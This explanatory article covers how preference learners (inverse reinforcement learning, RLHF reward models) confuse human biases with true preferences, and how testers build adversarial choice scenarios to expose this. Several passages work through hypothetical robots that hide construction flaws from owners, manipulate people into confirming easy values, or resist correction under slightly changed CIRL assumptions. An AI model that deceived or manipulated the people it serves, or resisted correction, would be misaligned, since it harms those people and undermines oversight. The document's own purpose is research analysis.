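# Adversarial test cases that separate human biases from true preferences in preference-learning systems

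## What a preference learner assumes about the people it learns from

A preference learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or actions. Recommender systems and robots that learn tasks by watching people both contain one, and chatbot developers train one on people's judgements of the chatbot's answers. These systems can't observe values directly, so each needs an assumption about how people's values affect what they do, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong values. Adversarial test cases are choice scenarios that researchers build to expose this kind of error.

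A person buys doughnuts on the way home most evenings but says they wish they didn't. The purchases could mean that the person wants doughnuts despite what they say, or that they would rather go without but give in to temptation. A system that only predicts purchases can ignore the difference, but one that plans the person's route home or stocks their kitchen has to distinguish the two explanations because they call for opposite actions.

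*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the same difficulty with a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. The answer may also depend on the food, since the same guest might be glad to see more salad. A host who assumed that all heavy eating is weakness of will would therefore also make mistakes. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that algorithms which learn preferences by observing behaviour fail to reflect those preferences wherever psychological biases affect the behaviour.

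### Reward functions, policies and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) provides the vocabulary for stating the problem exactly. A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what a person values. A policy is the rule for what the person does in each situation, e.g., buy when passing the shop, walk on when there is no shop. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π, and any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy is compatible with the person's behaviour.

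At least two pairs of planner and reward function are compatible with the doughnut purchases: a high reward for doughnuts with a planner that picks the best option, or a low reward with a planner that gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand. When a bias and a preference would each produce the observed choice, the two are confounded. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem establishes that this problem is general, because a policy never has a unique decomposition into planner and reward function.

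Nobody can observe a person's planner, so the designer of a preference learner has to assume one. This assumed planner is called the human model, and a mismatch between it and how the person actually chooses is called misspecification.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm uses the human model to compute how probable each action would be for a person with those values. It then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took, and gives more weight to candidates that make the observed behaviour more probable. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model with 360 million parameters that Google fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic,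 distance, safety and scenery. In such data, a driver who keeps to a familiar road out of habit looks the same as one who likes the road, and only the human model can separate them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models, is based on learning from pairwise comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting how people would rate them. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. Here the human model is the formula that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer. Training the reward model adjusts its scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. If a cognitive bias makes annotators favour certain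 answers, the scores reflect that bias, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the language model may then reproduce or even amplify it.

### Boltzmann rationality

Both methods usually rely on the same human model, Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number, beta:

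P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. Beta, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At beta 0 all options are equally likely, and as beta grows without limit the person always takes the best one. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the logistic form:

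P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose going home with fruit has a reward of 2 and going home with doughnuts has a reward of 1. At beta 1 the person takes the fruit 73% of the time, and at beta 3 they take it 95% of the time.

A preference learner uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from choices. If the person buys doughnuts on nine evenings out of ten, the odds are nine to one, so beta times the difference in reward must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A learner with beta set to 1 therefore places doughnuts about 2.2 points above fruit, and a learner with beta set to 3 places them about 0.7 points above. The choices determine only the product of beta and the reward difference, since doubling every reward and halving beta leaves each probability unchanged. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues,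 2022) reports that earlier work often left beta at 1 by default or gave it one fixed value for every kind of feedback. But every positive beta gives doughnuts the higher reward, so a learner using this model cannot conclude from the purchases that the person prefers fruit and gives in to temptation.

The model is still popular, in large part because it is convenient. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that demonstrations, comparisons and even pushing a robot away or switching it off can all count as choices of this type, so a single formula can combine evidence from all of them.

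*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also collects theoretical arguments for the model. It satisfies an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. It is also the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that adds the least information, given certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proves that the Boltzmann rule is the only one that satisfies a version of Luce's condition, gives better actions higher probability, and meets matching conditions on the value of having options. But Pitis offers these axioms as a standard for designing artificial agents, so the proof is not evidence that people choose this way.

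Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, the decision-maker always takes the best option, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. On this account, the person who went home without doughnuts on the tenth evening was still choosing the best option, perhaps because there had been cake at the office. Behavior that a learner treats as error may reflect a preference for something outside its data.

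Luce's condition also leads to the duplicates problem, which *LESS is More* (2020), a robotics paper, discusses. If a shop offers one doughnut and one apple of equal reward, the formula gives the doughnut a probability of one half. Adding a second, identical doughnut raises the probability of choosing a doughnut to two thirds, even though the customer's tastes haven't changed.

### Noise, bias and two kinds of error

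Boltzmann rationality treats every departure from the best option as random noise, which becomes less likely the more reward the departure gives up. A bias is a systematic departure from choosing what serves the person's reward function. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of how to model human investors, divides suboptimal behaviour into these two kinds, and *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) states that Boltzmann rationality fails to capture the systematic kind.

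Temptation is a good example because psychologists have a formula for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of a reward by a number that grows with the delay. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this by dividing by one plus the delay in days. A payment of $110 tomorrow is then worth 55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. If both payments are a month further away, $100 after 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 after 31 days about 3.4, so the person plans to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. The doughnut buyer may likewise leave work intending to go straight home, then change their mind a few steps from the shop. This reversal is systematic, so it will happen again the next day.

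More data corrects for random lapses but not for a bias that determines most of a person's choices. Random lapses average out, and the option the person prefers is the one they choose more often. With the bias, the person keeps choosing the other option, and a learner that treats those choices as preferences becomes steadily more confident in a wrong answer.

A learner can therefore make two kinds of error. Prediction error is the gap between the choices it forecasts and the choices people make. Error about values is the gap between the reward function it infers and the one the person has. It leads to regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function or policy instead of the best one. A learner that expects doughnuts on nine evenings out of ten may forecast the doughnut buyer's choices perfectly and still infer the opposite of what the person values. Evans and colleagues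 give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what they value.

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that learns its owner's eating habits and restocks accordingly. The owner, who cannot resist Doritos, has chosen to keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner always finishes them, the pantry switches to large bags and then stocks more of those, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. Kleinberg et al. argue that more data would help the pantry predict what the owner will eat but would not by itself clarify what the owner wants.

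In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano considers the extreme case of a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner would have nothing left to predict, but Christiano thinks the problem of finding a reasonable account of what the person wants would remain wide open. Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but accuracy doesn't show which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

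The missing property is called identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would in principle reveal it. Some failures of identifiability are harmless, such as not knowing the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect their order. Others disappear once the learner has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that not knowing the planner is worse, because watching the person in many more tasks may not solve the problem.

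The kind of data matters. Fifty years of till receipts would not settle the doughnut case, but a record of the person's walks might help if it showed a regular detour around the shop. Evans and colleagues model an agent who takes a longer route to avoid temptation. Even a detour needs interpreting, though, since the person may just like a long walk. At some point the learner needs a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a value, which observation alone cannot supply.

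### What "true preference" means in a test

A tester needs to know a person's true preference to judge whether a learner's inference is right, but researchers use "true preference" to mean different things.

Testers often stipulate the true preference. In a simulation, the tester writes the reward function and programs a simulated person with biases to pursue it. The method also works with live participants if they agree to pursue an assigned goal. Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward function and ask for feedback that serves it, which lets the researchers estimate beta. The tester knows the preference exactly, but the test may reveal less about how people pursue their own goals than about how they pursue assigned ones.

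Other testers use questions that have a correct answer. Horter and colleagues draw on a set of 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the sunk cost fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. They also cite the Linda problem, in which most people rate it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though the first can't be more probable than the second. They work on the assumption that people hold true preferences that a bias can obscure, and they treat the correct answer as what a person would choose after deliberation. This is reasonable for matters of fact but a weaker guide to values, because someone who gets the Linda problem wrong has misjudged a probability and has not acted against anything they want. A choice such as whether to eat a doughnut also has no correct answer to check against.

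The remaining sense of "true preference" is the choice that a person endorses on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan divide the user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and they take the forward-looking self's preferences to be the actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and they acknowledge the alternative view that the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. This sense comes closest to the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but testers who adopt it usually have to ask people what they would want on reflection, and the answers are themselves behaviour with its own distortions. For example, the doughnut buyer may sincerely regret the purchase, or may express regret only because the colleague listening is on a diet.

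Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so there is no ready-made preference for a learner to find.

Tests of this kind have no standard protocol. Researchers have drawn on behavioural economics, cognitive psychology, econometrics, robotics and the training of language models, and each field brought its own measure of success. Ghosal and colleagues compute regret under a stipulated reward function. Horter and colleagues measure how often a trained model prefers the unbiased answer, while Evans and colleagues compare their algorithm's inferences with those of impartial human judges who see the same behaviour. A learner could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a reported success means little unless the reader knows what the testers meant by "true preference".

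## How to build a choice scenario that confounds bias with preference

When a tester stipulates the true preference, the test can follow five steps:

1. Fix a reward function. Say that an evening with fruit is worth 1 point more to the doughnut buyer than an evening with doughnuts.
2. Pick a bias, such as giving in to whatever is close at hand, and work out how a person with this reward function and this bias would choose.
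3. Find a situation where the biased choice is also the best choice under a different reward function. On a route past the shop, a person who gives in to temptation buys doughnuts, and so does a person who prefers them.
4. Pass the choices to the preference learner, which infers a reward function using its own human model.
5. Let the learner act on that reward function, and measure the regret under the reward function from step 1.

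Step 3 takes the most work. *Human irrationality* (2021), for example, simulates a short-sighted walker that heads for the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far ahead to see. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester can also hand step 3 to a search algorithm. The search looks for the scenario with the most regret among those where the learner still fits the choices well:

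maximise over x: V(R\*) − V(R̂ₓ)

subject to: misfit(x) ≤ ε

Here x is the scenario, R\* is the true reward function, and R̂ₓ is the reward function the learner infers from choices made in x. V(R) is the true reward a learner earns by following the best policy for R, so the first line is the regret. Misfit is the average log-probability of the choices under their actual frequencies, minus the average under the learner's fitted model. It is zero when the learner predicts as well as possible, and ε is the largest misfit the tester allows. Without this limit, the search could return failures an engineer would catch just by checking the learner's predictions.

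The search also needs a limit on how strange the simulated person may be. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) builds such a limit into a test of assistive robots, including one that has to infer the location of the itch it scratches. The algorithm searches for human movements that minimise the robot's reward while staying within a set distance of natural movement. A second network estimates this distance by learning to tell the adversarial movements from natural ones. Since nobody knows the right distance in advance, the algorithm repeats the search at many distances and plots how badly the robot fails at each. It found failures more effectively than an expert did by hand, though "natural" here meant close to the movements of a simulated person.

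*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) constructs a hypothetical person whose behavior is close to the assumed human model but still leads the learner to an arbitrarily large error about rewards.

### Failures that show in the fit

Every model of human choice rules out some patterns of choices, whatever the rewards. If people produce one of these patterns, the learner cannot fit their choices, and a tester can see that the model is wrong. The Boltzmann formula directly rules out at least two such patterns.

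Take the ratio of the probabilities of two options, A and B. Both have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side does not depend on the other options, which is Luce's condition, so adding a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. Suppose customers split evenly between fruit and fresh doughnuts, and the shop then adds stale doughnuts, which psychologists call a decoy. If 2% of customers buy the stale doughnuts, the formula predicts 49% for each of the original options. If fresh doughnuts instead rise to 60% and fruit falls to 38%, the odds of choosing fresh doughnuts over fruit have moved from 1 to about 1.6, and no set of rewards fits both menus.

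Choices cannot run in a circle either. The logarithm of the odds between two options equals beta times their difference in reward, and around a circle these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, all three log-odds are positive, so they cannot sum to zero. The learner's best fit gives the options equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. With 100 choices per pair, 70 is four standard errors above the predicted 50.

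A learner that fits a separate beta to each menu can explain more choice patterns. If adding an option changes the odds between two others from 3:1 to 2:1, the person could be choosing less carefully. But the learner still cannot explain a reversal from 3:1 to 1:3 or cyclic choices, because a positive beta never changes which option has the higher reward.

Economists have long built such test cases by hand. The best known is the Allais paradox, from 1953, which targets expected utility theory, the view that people weigh the utility of each payoff by its probability. One menu offers $1 million for certain, or else an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other offers an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Someone who takes the certain million must have

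0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0)

If the same person takes the 10% chance of $5 million from the other menu, the inequality has to point the other way, so no utility function is consistent with both choices.

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) automate the search for such menus in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*. They train a neural network on people's choices from nearly 10,000 lottery menus to predict choices from new ones. One algorithm then proposes menus, and another looks for the utility function that best explains the network's predictions on them. The first algorithm adjusts its menus to maximize the remaining error. For lotteries with two payoffs, the search produced 881 anomalies. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would pick a lottery that was worse by any reasonable standard, but others were of kinds that Mullainathan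 and Rambachan had not found in the literature.

They then tested 60 of the anomalies on 1,047 people playing for real money. In the two-payoff category that resembles a known effect, 11.4% of choices violated expected utility theory, compared with 7.2% for three-payoff lotteries and 13.7% in the median Allais experiment with real money. These rates are low enough for noise to explain much of the result. People would only have to pick the wrong lottery by accident about 6% of the time to produce the typical three-payoff anomaly, though a few anomalies would require nearly 20%.

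A poor fit shows that the human model is wrong, but not what people value. Someone who takes the certain million may be overreacting to a 1% risk, or may truly value certainty.

### Failures that leave the fit intact

A more dangerous failure doesn't show up as poor fit. If the doughnut buyer gives in on nine evenings out of ten, a Boltzmann learner rates doughnuts (ln 9)/β points above fruit, whatever positive β it assumes. The fitted model then predicts doughnuts 90% of the time, which matches the buyer's choices exactly. At β = 1, the standard error of the 2.2-point gap falls from about 0.33 after 100 choices to about 0.03 after 10,000.

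The learner may also leave the person worse off than their own choices would. If fruit is really worth 1 point more than a doughnut, the doughnut buyer loses 0.9 points an evening on average, because they go home with fruit one evening in ten. If a delivery service acts on the inferred rewards, it brings doughnuts every evening and they lose the full point each time.

Estimating beta from data does not reliably help. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with an optimism bias and found that a learner with a fitted beta did about as badly as one with beta fixed at 1. In these simulations, regret grew as the bias moved people further from Boltzmann rationality.

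### The keyboard and the random number

A richer human model would let the learner consider a bias as one of its hypotheses, but an example from Armstrong shows why this may not solve the problem. It draws on a classic experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The experimenters asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what they would actually pay. The digits strongly affected the answers.

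In Armstrong's simplified version, a person who hears no number values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. After hearing a number s, they bid

¾ · $25 + ¼ · s + noise

If the numbers average 50, the mean bid is $18.75 + $12.50 = $31.25.

The learner can quickly rule out that the keyboard is worth $25 and the bids vary around that value only because of noise. With 16 bids, the standard error of the mean would be $1.25, so a mean of $31.25 would be five standard errors too high. But two explanations remain. In one, the keyboard is worth $25 and the person has an anchoring bias. In the other, the person bids what the keyboard is worth to them, and it really is worth more to them after they hear a high number. Every possible bid is as likely under one explanation as under the other, so no number of bids can separate them.

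The two explanations are also equally simple, because each adds the same term, s/4, one to the planner and the other to the reward function. The learner could break the tie by penalising complicated reward functions more heavily, but it would then misread people whose tastes are complicated, as tastes in food and music often are.

A different kind of choice can separate these two explanations. In a hypothetical test, the person will be able to buy the keyboard at a fixed price of $15, and beforehand they can pay to hear the number 90 instead of 10. If the number really changes what the keyboard is worth to them, it will be worth $41.25 ($18.75 + $22.50) after they hear 90 and $21.25 after they hear 10, so they should pay up to $20 to hear 90. If the effect is a bias, the keyboard is worth $25 either way and they should pay nothing.

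The fixed price determines whether the bias can change the outcome. At $15, the person would buy even at the lower of the two anchored valuations, so the bias has no effect on the choice. At $30, a person with the bias would buy at a loss after hearing 90 and decline after hearing 10, so they would have a reason to care which number they hear. The tester should also offer a set fee, say $5, instead of asking for a bid, because the numbers in the question could anchor the bid.

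If the person refuses to pay, that rules out the simple preference explanation, but a more complex model of their planning makes both explanations fit again. Perhaps the number does change what the keyboard is worth to them, and they fail to foresee this when they plan. If they pay, the anchoring explanation can be kept in the same way, by assuming that they also make forecasting mistakes and expect the keyboard to be worth $20 more to them after a high number.

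| Explanation | True value of the keyboard | Mean bid | Most they would pay to hear 90 instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| Anchoring bias | $25 | $31.25 | $0 |
| Preference for high numbers | $18.75 + s/4 | $31.25 | $20 |
| The same preference, which the person does not foresee | $18.75 + s/4 | $31.25 | $0 |
| Anchoring bias that also affects forecasts | $25 | $31.25 | $20 |

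The test is still useful because each explanation must then include a specific claim about how people plan, and psychologists may have independent evidence about that claim. But the no-free-lunch theorem implies that some rival explanation will always fit the choices, so the tester eventually has to decide which planners are plausible enough to consider.

One way to decide whether an effect is a bias or a preference is to trust the person's own view. If a person who knows about the effect pays to avoid hearing any number before they bid, it seems reasonable to call it a bias. But this assumes that people are right about what they value, which choices alone cannot confirm.

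### Three chocolate sellers

The short essay *Three anchorings* shows how much classifying an effect as a bias or a preference depends on judgement. It describes three pairs of chocolate sales, each differing in one detail. In the first pair, the buyer thinks of a different irrelevant number before naming a price. In the second, the seller is either ordinarily polite or very rude. In the third, the chocolate is either delicious or disgusting. The essay predicts that the detail will change the price in every pair. It also predicts that almost everyone will call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, but that people will disagree about the effect of rudeness. The essay does not test these predictions, but they seem plausible.

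The three cases work well as a matched set because a learner that sees only the details and the prices has the same kind of evidence each time. It can sort the cases as people do only if it also assumes something about what counts as a mistake. The rude seller case tests whether the learner is unsure when it should be. Someone might pay less because the rudeness put them in a bad mood, or because they don't want to reward it, and a learner that confidently picks one explanation has gone beyond the evidence.

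*Anchoring vs taste* uses a small model in which a simulated person watches a film scene and then says how much they would pay for a chocolate bar. In one version, the scene shows a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, it shows whether the bar contains nuts. The person offers £1 after seeing the low number or no nuts, and £3 after seeing the high number or nuts, so the offers are the same in both versions.

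The difference lies inside the simulated person, who has one component that describes the situation and another that sets a price. The describing component passes on the presence of nuts but not the number on the wheel, which affects the price by another route. *Anchoring vs taste* adds the normative assumption that anything the describing component leaves out is irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, the effect of the wheel is a bias and the taste for nuts is a preference. But another simulated person could behave identically while passing on the number instead of the nuts, and the same assumption would make the effect of the wheel a preference and the taste for nuts a bias. A test that uses only behaviour could not tell these two people apart.

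### When the learner chooses the questions

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the learner acts as well as watches. A person and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot infers it from the person's actions, assuming that the person plays optimally. Critics devised three scenarios in which this assumption misleads the robot, even if it can predict perfectly well what the person will do.

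The first scenario involves circular preferences. Offered two options at a time, a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Offered all three, they pick A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3. The robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses: A, B and C are worth either 0, 10 and 5 or 0, 5 and 10. It loses 1 point if it shows all three. The robot reasons that a person who sees only B and C will take whichever is worth 10, while showing all three would yield only 9. It therefore offers B and C, the person takes B, and the robot concludes that B is worth 10. If it had offered all three, the person would have picked C more often than B, which would have tended to support the other hypothesis. Circular choices would normally show up as a poor fit, but here the robot never offers the menus that would reveal them.

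In another scenario, a person wants to solve a hard puzzle but needs a hint to do it. The robot knows this, but its inference method assumes that anyone who wanted to solve the puzzle would succeed. When the person gives up, the robot infers that they weren't interested. If giving a hint carries even a small penalty, the robot never gives one, so it never sees how the person would have responded.

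The last scenario has the highest stakes. A robot builds houses, and the owner approves each one or has it torn down. The robot can build a flawless house 80% of the time, and it can always hide any flaws. An ordinary house is worth 10 if the owner approves it and 0 if they reject it. An approved house with hidden flaws is worth −100 if the owner objects to manipulation and 11 if they like it.

Suppose these last two values apply whenever the robot tries to hide flaws, except that an owner who objects to manipulation still gets 10 from a house that turns out flawless. Building openly is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hiding flaws is worth 11 if the owner likes manipulation. If the owner objects, the robot expects them to act optimally by rejecting flawed houses and approving the rest, which is also worth 8. Hiding flaws therefore looks at least as good as building openly in both cases.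 But a real owner cannot see the flaws and approves every house. If they object to manipulation, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, a regret of 20 per house. The robot, however, takes their approval of flawed houses as proof that they like manipulation. This result depends on how the rewards are interpreted. If such an owner got −100 from every approved house where the robot had tried to hide flaws, even a flawless one, the robot would need to be at least 73% sure that the owner liked manipulation before it chose to hide flaws.

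*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* later found a similar sensitivity in CIRL's safety results. Minor changes to three assumptions, including that the person is rational, can produce agents that resist correction.

### Would a Bayesian learner be fooled?

A natural reply is that these robots are using the wrong model. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. If the prior covers the ways people are irrational, the learner can work out what a person values and how their choices depart from those values at the same time.

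Christiano and another commenter, jessicata, defended a version of this view in comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. Armstrong argued that a CIRL agent would manipulate people into confirming whichever values were easiest to satisfy. Christiano answered that this could not happen if the agent used a single model in which people's values were fixed before it acted. If the agent didn't know it could change what people said, it would have no reason to try to manipulate them, and if it did know, it would not treat their words as evidence of what they had valued all along.

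jessicata gave an example in which an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, so the expected value is −1. The agent also expects the person to report their tastes with 80% accuracy whether or not it gives them any. It therefore has nothing to gain from doing so. On jessicata's account, manipulation of the kind Armstrong described requires two inconsistent models, one for predicting people and another for interpreting them, and nobody in the CIRL literature had proposed that.

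The reply works well for the puzzle, because a learner that allows for the person being stuck can give one hint and see whether they go back to it. The reply also works for the house. A learner that accounts for owners' inability to see hidden flaws learns nothing about their values from approval. If it starts with equal probability on the two hypotheses about those values, the expected value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−12) = −0.5 for hiding flaws and 8 for building openly, so it builds openly. With circular preferences, the learner could discover the circle by offering more menus, but it would still need a way to decide which choices to respect.

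For confounded explanations, the reply fails. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two explanations give to the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(choices | bias) / P(choices | preference)

When both explanations predict every choice equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds never change. As jessicata points out in the thread, people might like apples, or might not like them but act as if they did, and no amount of data would separate the two. Such a learner would stay uncertain, which is better than growing more confident as a Boltzmann learner does, but it would still have to act. Suppose the delivery service gives even odds to the doughnut buyer preferring doughnuts by 2.2 points and preferring fruit by 1 point. Doughnuts then have the higher expected value, by 0.6 points, so the service brings them every evening.

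That decision depends on how the learner compares points under one hypothesis with points under the other. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* notes that rescaling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, so the comparison has to come from the prior rather than from behaviour. It also describes how manipulation could return. If a person pursues one goal when the robot leaves them alone and another when it manipulates them, the robot could treat them as perfectly rational, with a single reward function that switches between the two goals. Formally, the robot would only be learning about this reward function, but in practice it would be choosing which goal the person ended up with.

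Christiano conceded in the same thread that a good enough model of how people's values relate to their behaviour would be very hard to build, and doubted it was possible. The Bayesian reply is therefore best read as describing what a good learner would need, without showing that anyone can write down the prior.

### Choosing scenarios on which two models disagree

The scenarios that best expose a confounded learner reveal little about whether a bias or a true preference explains the choice, because both explanations predict the same one. To separate them, a tester needs scenarios in which the two explanations predict different choices, and several fields have methods for finding these.

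*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed testing vision networks on images that two of them classify in clearly different ways. At least one network must be wrong about such an image, and human viewers can show which. An ordinary adversarial example may fool both networks in the same way, which gives little evidence about which one is more like a person. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) later found that controversial images made it easier to identify the correct model of how people judge faces, especially when the data were noisy. It also cautioned that accuracy on these images is useful only for comparing models, since they are designed to be unusually hard. A preference learner's score on adversarial choices is likewise a poor guide to how often it would fail on ordinary ones.

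Cognitive scientists have a similar method, adaptive design optimisation, which picks each new question to be as informative as possible about which model is right, given the answers so far. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) describes the method as successful in studies of memory and decision-making. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, used the same principle to choose versions of a simple game. They compared these versions with designs picked by a group of experts, and report that optimising for information made it both possible and cheaper to distinguish between models of the players.

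The best designs can use payoffs that look odd. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) considers a task in which people choose repeatedly among three options that pay out with different probabilities. Experimenters usually choose moderate probabilities, but the optimal design used 0, 0 and 0.6 in one block and 1, 1 and 0 in another. When two options always pay, a person gains nothing by switching between them, so repeated switching reveals a habit or a taste for variety that ordinary payoffs would hide.

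More recent work runs the whole cycle of fitting a model and choosing the next test. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, asked 1,400 people to predict the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones. After each round, they fitted a neural network to people's predictions and searched for the kind of sequence on which it would perform worst relative to an ideal learner. A new group of 100 people tried that kind of sequence, and the cycle repeated. Networks trained on six tasks chosen this way had a lower worst-case error than networks trained on six tasks chosen largely at random. The method relies on people doing well where the fitted model does badly, and in this experiment they did. That assumption could fail in a test of biases, because people may make the same mistakes as the model.

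In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had language models propose both the theories and the experiments. In their task, people choose between two products using ratings from several experts who differ in reliability. If the most reliable expert recommends one product and the other four experts recommend the second, a person who follows the best expert will choose differently from a person who counts recommendations, so the system looks for cases like this.

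The first tests used simulated people whose strategies were known. After five rounds, the system's better theory was statistically indistinguishable from the true one when the choices contained no noise. The system did worse when coin flips replaced 75% of the choices, and it needed 20 rounds to approximate the behaviour of simulated people who followed strange rules, such as going against the majority. A tester looking for an unfamiliar bias should expect the same difficulty. With real participants, the system proposed that people become less sensitive to differences between ratings as the ratings get higher. A preregistered study on new participants confirmed the theory's distinctive predictions.

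These methods can only distinguish between models that predict different behaviour in at least one scenario. If a bias and a preference would produce the same behaviour in every available scenario, none of those scenarios can show which explanation is right.

### Rules for designing a test

A good test changes only one factor at a time, as each pair of chocolate sales does. By contrast, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used sentence pairs on which language models disagreed to show where their predictions failed, but the results could not explain why because the models differed in architecture, training data and much else. To test a preference learner, the tester should hold the person's reward function fixed while changing the bias, or vice versa.

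The test also needs a control in which the bias and the preference lead to different choices. For the doughnut buyer, the tester could ask on Monday what they would like delivered on Friday. If they buy doughnuts only because the shop is close, they should order fruit, whereas a person who prefers doughnuts should order those. A learner that correctly predicts an order of fruit but still fills the kitchen with doughnuts has failed to use evidence that could have corrected it. If it had seen only the walks past the shop, the error would be partly due to the data. Running the learner on a simulated person without the bias also helps, because a learner that fails there too has some other problem.

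Finally, the tester should write down the rival explanations, and what each predicts, before collecting any data. In the keyboard test, the tester has to decide whether to allow that people may mispredict their own tastes. If the tester allows this, a refusal to pay $5 to hear the higher number doesn't settle whether the preference is real. Otherwise, the refusal counts against a real preference, and anyone who defends that preference afterwards has to argue for adding the assumption.

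## Proofs that behaviour alone does not determine a person's values

When a bias and a preference fit the same choices, collecting more choices may not separate them. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their Occam's razor paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that even if a learner had every observation it could ever make of a person, the person could still have any values.

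### What the learner knows

Their setting has a finite list of situations, called states, and a finite list of actions. A transition rule gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The learner is given all of this, along with the person's full policy, even for states they will never reach. It can already predict the person perfectly, so watching them for longer would add nothing. It is not given the reward function, which scores each action in each state between −1 and 1, or the planner, which could be any function from reward functions to policies.

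To keep the proofs short, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only people who do the same thing every time they return to a state, which excludes anyone who learns from experience. They note that the results also hold without this restriction.

The two older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, the unknown scale of the rewards and the lack of varied environments, arise even when the person always picks the best option. An unknown planner is a different problem because, unlike rescaling the rewards, assuming a different planner can reverse the doughnut buyer's inferred food preference. Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. If a commuter who has only ever had a bus switches to the train when a station opens, they may like trains or be drawn to anything new.

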